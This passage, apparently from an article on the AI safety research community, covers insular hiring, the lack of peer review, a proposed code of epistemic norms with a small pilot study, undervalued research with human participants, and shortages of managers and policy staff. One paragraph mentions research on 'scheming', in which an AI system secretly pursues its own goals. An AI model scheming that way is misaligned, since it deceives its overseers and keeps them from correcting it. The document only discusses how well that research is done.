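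Choosing people one already knows also saves time. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that a stranger needs vetting in a way that someone he knows does not. This is reasonable for one hiring decision, but if many programmes do it, places will tend to go to people with contacts in the field, who are the most likely to stay in it without help. Newcomers from other countries or disciplines are harder to vet, but a place could change what they study much more than it would for someone with contacts.

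The ties come partly from the field's history. Until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Because universities did not take them seriously, safety researchers had good reason to build their own institutions and rely on each other.

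Universities now have much more reason to take part, because students want to study AI safety and faculty can get grants for it. UC Santa Cruz invited its science faculty to apply for Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants less than a year after Ahmed spoke there. Such grants could bring in people with weaker ties to the existing network. They could also extend that network into universities, if professors learn which topics get funded and adjust their proposals.

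### Research without referees

Much AI safety research appears on LessWrong or as preprints, without formal peer review. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning conferences. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people outside the group may be the ones who would spot a flaw in an argument.

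As an example of what can go wrong, Transformer cites critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics take the danger of scheming seriously, but note that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and that people worried about rogue AI may see it too readily.

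The usual defence of skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. That is an eighth of the time left for someone who expects AI to transform the world in two years, but just over 1% for someone who expects it to take 20. The defence therefore depends on forecasts, and many of those come from the same community with little outside review, which is the kind of reinforcement Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

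Peer review in computer science also works poorly. Overworked reviewers have begun to have ChatGPT do their reviews, which the organisers of ICML, one of the main conferences, have condemned. Most machine-learning researchers read new work as preprints anyway. A discussion on LessWrong can be faster and more detailed than a referee's report, though participants are more likely to share the author's assumptions.

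### A proposed code of norms

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that makes claims about safety, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. The code would require stronger evidence when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse. Navaie compares this with aviation, where engineers have to show that particular failures are extremely unlikely, not just that average performance is strong. He doesn't suggest a numerical target for AI because nobody has the failure statistics to support one.

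The code would require researchers to leave records that others can inspect, with four levels of disclosure for results that are commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish. It would not certify an AI system as safe.

To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie coded ten alignment papers himself.

| Feature | Papers that had it | 95% interval for all such papers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
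| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

With no successes in ten papers, the top of the interval for verification comes from

1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.28

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. But a paper counted as verified only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its own main claim. Other teams usually check a result after publication, so new papers in most sciences would score close to zero. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way, but it would be more informative if it also looked for later replications.

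In practice, a researcher who follows the code and waits for an outside team to check a result may also lose credit to someone who doesn't wait. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed the scoring system for conferences, funders and laboratories to use. The concentration of money could help here, because a funder that supplies more than half of the private money could make outside checks a condition of its larger grants and pay for them. The checks would do less to reduce insularity if the checkers came from the same small network.

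### Present harms and research with people

Critics also say AI safety neglects harms that AI already causes. Gleave told McLean that researchers in the two fields often want the same things, such as independent audits and tests before release. He added that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good trial run for aligning it in other ways. Former CAIS philosophy fellows made a similar case when they argued for a broader definition of AI safety.

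A related complaint concerns methods. Bo and colleagues also had the 93 researchers in their survey rate the usefulness of different methods for studying four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard on users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious, current risks, researchers with a sociotechnical background, who study AI together with its users and institutions, rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for risks that lie in the future. For a serious future risk such as human extinction, the model therefore implies these gaps:

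Sociotechnical: 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41

Technical: 0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09

Technical researchers considered the two approaches about equally useful for studying extinction, a milder view than critics sometimes attribute to them. But these researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

Bo and colleagues write that AI safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity" and suggest adding tracks for research with people. They were commenting on their results and did not measure what fellows study. Their claim is plausible, because a 12-week fellowship leaves little time to get ethics approval and recruit volunteers. Cost also matters. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.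 Mentors can also discourage research with people. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores, described slipping social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

Some of the resistance is reasonable. Interviewees criticised badly designed trials, and companies may update a model before a study of its users is finished. The people who volunteered for interviews were probably more sympathetic to research with human subjects than the field as a whole, and everyone on Bo's team does such research.

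AI ethics has a similar bias. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, artists and activists. It concludes that work gained some legitimacy when it used numbers, automation and scholarly authority, while work based on lived experience did not. This preference for what can be counted seems to come at least partly from computer science, which both fields share.

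One of Bo's interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen a promising move towards funding sociotechnical research. Another, a manager at a non-profit without its own ethics board, funds student fellowships at universities so that the research can take place there. A fellowship like that could change research direction in an easily observed way, since a student who would otherwise have built a benchmark would interview users instead.

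### The missing founders, managers and policy staff

Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, complains instead that the training programmes are designed too much around aspiring researchers. This is likely because the mentors are mostly researchers, who know how to teach research, and papers are the easiest result to show a funder. Someone who leaves a fellowship to manage a team may help ten people publish without appearing on any paper.

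A rough calculation shows why managers matter. Suppose that half of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish safety fellowships in 2026 stay in the field, and that one manager can supervise eight of them. Both assumptions are invented. The field would then need 125 to 156 more managers, equal to more than a tenth of the workforce McAleese counted in 2025. If it can't find them, some new researchers will have no useful job to go to, and training more will do little good.

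The field has long neglected policy. Three of McLean's respondents said that it had underestimated public outreach and government, and one blamed a general mistrust of governments in the circles where the field began. Holly Elmore suspected that technical people had convinced themselves that the work they enjoyed was also the most important.

This has changed, at least in numbers. In McAleese's counts, policy, governance and other non-technical jobs rose from a quarter of the field in 2022 to 45% in 2025, though the earlier count probably missed many of them. Fellowships such as MATS now offer policy tracks. Research training also sometimes produces founders, such as Hobbhahn, and people who have done research may be better at managing it. But a programme that selects for research skill will find such founders mostly by luck. It may also give up influence over research direction, because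 a good research manager or grantmaker helps decide what many other people work on.
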